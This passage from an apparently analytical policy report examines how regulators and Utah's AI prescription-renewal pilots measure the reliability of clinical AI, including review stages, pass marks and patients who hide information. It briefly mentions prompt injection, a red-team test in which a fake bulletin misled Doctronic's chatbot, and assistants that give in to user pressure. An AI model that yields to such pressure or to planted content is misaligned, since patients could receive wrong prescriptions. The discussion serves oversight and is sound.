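Other federal action has focused on national security. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that sets up a voluntary framework for government access to highly advanced models, including before release. The order addresses these models' security risks, so a model could pass that review and still agree with a patient who plays down heart attack symptoms.

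### Banks and voluntary standards

US bank regulators have asked for evidence about models for longer than most regulators. In guidance from 2011, they told banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and have independent staff challenge it. Those checks would suit a lender that uses a language model to judge a borrower's excuse for a missed payment. In 2026, however, the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI. Banks still have general duties to manage risk and explain refusals of credit, but the new guidance doesn't cover how to test a language model against a persuasive borrower.

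Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to naming the problem of users shaping a model's input. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. A 2024 supplement on generative AI covers prompt injection, whether typed by a user or hidden in a document, and recommends adversarial testing, but it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

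ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. The certificate doesn't cover how often a model fails, so a certified company could still run an assistant that gives in to user pressure half the time.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers mathematical methods for assessing whether a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes. These methods work best when testers can define the permitted changes exactly, such as a small alteration to every pixel in an image. Nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways a friend's opinion could be worded. None of these documents ties a numerical target for language models to the level of danger, as IEC 61508 does for shutdown systems.

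### Utah's staged pilots

Utah's agreements with AI companies are more specific. They state how many cases doctors must review before the software may act alone, and two of the pilots have pass marks.

The agreement for the Doctronic pilot, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, defines the first stage as the first 250 patients, across all drugs. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead describes it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. In the second stage, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the prescription has gone out. In the third, the agreement requires monthly review of 5–10% of renewals. Some accounts give a figure of 10% for the second stage, which doesn't match the agreement.

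The company Legion is running a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce defines the pilot's stages by the number of requests. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes Nolla's description of its acne service.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve before the patient gets the drug | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
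| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals a month | A random sample each month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Pass mark | Agreement with doctors, but no figure | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

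ASCO AI in Oncology reported that doctors reviewed cases daily in the second stage and weekly in the third, but Nolla describes less frequent reviews. The difference matters because with weekly reviews, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone notices.

The pilots also restrict which drugs the software can handle. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Legion's pilot excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). Legion's software must also pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

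In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter limits for Doctronic after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The proposal would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

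Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, users' complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition is weak because a patient who faints on the wrong dose may never connect the fainting with the renewal, or may not tell Doctronic.

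About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

In the later figures from Fierce Healthcare, the first reviewer agreed with Doctronic 91% of the time, which would fail both Nolla's 95% pass mark and Legion's 98%. Even the 97% reached with a second reviewer falls short of Legion's mark. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic, because some of the disagreements were requests for more information and the pilots may not define agreement in the same way. But Doctronic's agreement with the state sets no pass mark, so the state has to decide whether 91% is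 good enough after seeing the result. Setting a mark beforehand would have made it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result.

### What clean reviews would prove

If doctors found no errors in 250 independent cases, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. For 100 cases, the bound would be about 3%. If doctors found no errors for any of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, it would be about 0.24%.

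The pass marks allow some disagreements, so passing is weaker evidence than a record with none. Legion could have four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still exceed 98% agreement, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Nolla could have five in its first 100, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. These figures show how much uncertainty remains when a company moves to the next stage. They are not rates of harm, because doctors sometimes disagree over matters of taste.

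The bounds also apply only to patients like those the doctors reviewed. If 250 patients were spread evenly over about 190 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. But common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol will probably fill most of the sample, and the software may be allowed to renew some less common drugs alone before doctors have reviewed any renewals for them. JD Supra's version of the rule, with 250 renewals in each class, would have tested the less common drugs much better.

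Doctronic's system may also change before the doctors' count reaches 250 patients. The company's plan includes regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training, but the agreement doesn't require the count to restart after a change, so the 250 patients may be spread over several versions.

### Patients who mislead the system

Clean reviews are weak evidence about patients who hide things, because the doctors read the same history as the software. Suppose ten of the first 250 patients hide a side effect that should have stopped the renewal. The doctors would see no warning sign in those histories and approve all ten renewals. If they found no other problems, the review would record no errors and give a bound of 1.2% on the rate of errors they can see, while the true rate of wrong renewals was 4%. Reviewing 2,500 patients in the same way would lower the bound to 0.12%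 but leave the true rate at 4%.

The state's AI office knows about this gap. In its May memorandum, it listed facts that a patient may not volunteer and a pharmacy record won't show, such as new kidney disease, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a recent pregnancy. A full medical record might contain all three. The Office considered three options:

- **Require it:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment.
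- **Encourage it:** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and ask patients who declined for a reason.
- **Change nothing.**

The Office recommended the second option. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also noted that pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills from their own records, and that busy clinics often approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests.

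These are good reasons not to hold the software to a standard that few clinics meet. But even the memorandum describes the comparison as incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and old records matter most in long-term illness.

The Office's argument that the remaining drugs carry little risk is less convincing. The Office says the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But its own examples of useful records include three for drugs on Doctronic's list: kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and a bipolar diagnosis for someone taking a common type of antidepressant.

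The recommended option is also weak against deception because the patient chooses whether the check takes place. Someone who wants to hide a diagnosis can decline to share the record and cite privacy. Most people who decline will have nothing to hide, so citing privacy won't identify those who do. The proposed safeguards for blood-clot drugs are stronger against deception. A patient can lie about bleeding, but can't easily make up for a missing blood test with false answers.

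In the pilot's first months, an outside security report found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, according to the state's status page. Mindgard's test had also shown that a fake bulletin could mislead Doctronic's public chatbot. The Office replied that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That may well be right, but a reliability standard for user-influenced input also has to cover atypical users, including those who attack the system deliberately.

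### Utah's draft law

On 24 November, Utah's AI office published draft legislation for the state's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft divides clinical AI into tools that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review". Only the first kind could operate without a temporary agreement with the state.

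Meaningful review means that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and can change or reject it. The draft excludes five substitutes:

- reviewing only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
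- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case

By this definition, the later stages of all three pilots have no meaningful review, because they rely on samples or on checks after the fact. Courts or regulators could read the last exclusion to cover even the first stage of the Doctronic pilot, because a doctor who sees only the history that the software collected may have too little information to judge whether the patient left something out. The draft is open for comment and has no bill number, so its wording could change.

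Under the draft's liability rules, a clinician who acts on a wrong output would also be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. This would usually cover errors caused by a patient's well-hidden lie. Whoever controls a system that acts before review could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. That would give companies a reason to find their own errors, but probably less reason to look for deceptive patients, since someone who lied to get a prescription would have a weak claim.

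### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it cover these uses? | Does it name influence by users? | Does it set a number? | What evidence does it demand? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Many of them, from December 2027 | Partly: errors from interaction with people, and attacks by outsiders | No | Technical documentation and stated accuracy | Mostly the provider; authorities can inspect |
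| FDA exemption for decision support | Advice to professionals only | No | No | A basis that the professional can review | The professional |
| US bank guidance on models | Not generative AI | No | No | Validation and monitoring for the models it covers | The bank and its regulators |
| NIST framework and supplement | Any, if an organisation adopts them | Prompt injection, yes | No | Risk measurement and adversarial tests | The organisation |
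| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any, if an organisation adopts it | No | No | Records of how the organisation manages AI | The organisation, or an outside auditor |
| Utah's pilot agreements | Certain prescriptions | Identity and conflicting information, but not pressure | Cases to review; pass marks for Legion and Nolla | Doctors' reviews and regular reports | Company doctors and the state; outside auditors for Nolla |
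| Utah's draft law | Clinical AI in Utah | No | No | Review of each output, or a state agreement | Clinicians, the state and the courts |

The identity and drug-record conditions in Utah's agreements stop some false claims. For example, a patient can't easily renew someone else's prescription or double their own dose. But none of these rules requires measuring influence directly by running the same case with and without the influence and counting how often the decision changes.

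### Who should regulate?

The argument for staged pilots is that nobody can learn how patients will use a prescribing system without letting some of them use it. Keeping the first group small and having a doctor approve each prescription limits the harm while the state collects evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce described the pilot as a controlled test and kept the power to change or cancel it. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the same approach across the state's AI policy, in which officials study the technology under customised oversight before they write permanent rules.

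Delay can also harm patients. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The May memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, that could outweigh a fair number of errors. But people stop taking medicines for many reasons besides an expired prescription, and the state had no firm evidence of benefit when it last reported.

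Physicians objected first to how the pilot began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. Both statements can be true. The board only advises the Division of Professional Licensing, which administers the licensing laws and was a party to the agreement. Even so, consulting experts the state chose is a poor substitute for consulting the board, whose job is to give this advice.

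Michelle Mello, in her *JAMA Health Forum* commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), credits the pilot's safeguards but points to limited evidence from before launch and no plan for independent evaluation. She also criticises Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes occasional after the first cases.

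Utah has since acted on some of this. The May memorandum proposed deleting Doctronic's claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also proposed exempting claims about renewals under the pilot from Doctronic's cap on damages, which is $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. For the newer acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm and provides for state-vetted outside auditors. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that the wider programme would include outside evaluators. This is some evidence that a state can learn from its pilots, although the first patients used the service under the weaker terms.

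The case for federal review is partly legal. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's agreement suspends enforcement of state licensing rules, but a state can't waive federal law. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA not intervening, and a new commissioner or a serious injury could change that.

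FDA oversight could also have practical advantages. The agency could require evidence before launch and apply one standard in every state, whereas companies can now take a weak system to the state with the loosest requirements. It has more specialists than a small state office, and it could collect reports of harm from the whole country, which would reveal rare failures sooner. But a national approval would expose far more people to any mistake the FDA missed than the 250 in Doctronic's first phase.

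Federal review wouldn't automatically solve the problem of patients who mislead the software either. If the FDA accepted a comparison between the software and doctors who read the same histories, it would repeat Utah's omission on a larger scale. To avoid that, it would have to ask for tests in which the reviewers know something the patient has hidden.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Utah's draft, by contrast, would confine such systems to temporary pilots. Medicare payments could encourage wider use of these systems before any federal agency has set a limit on their failures.
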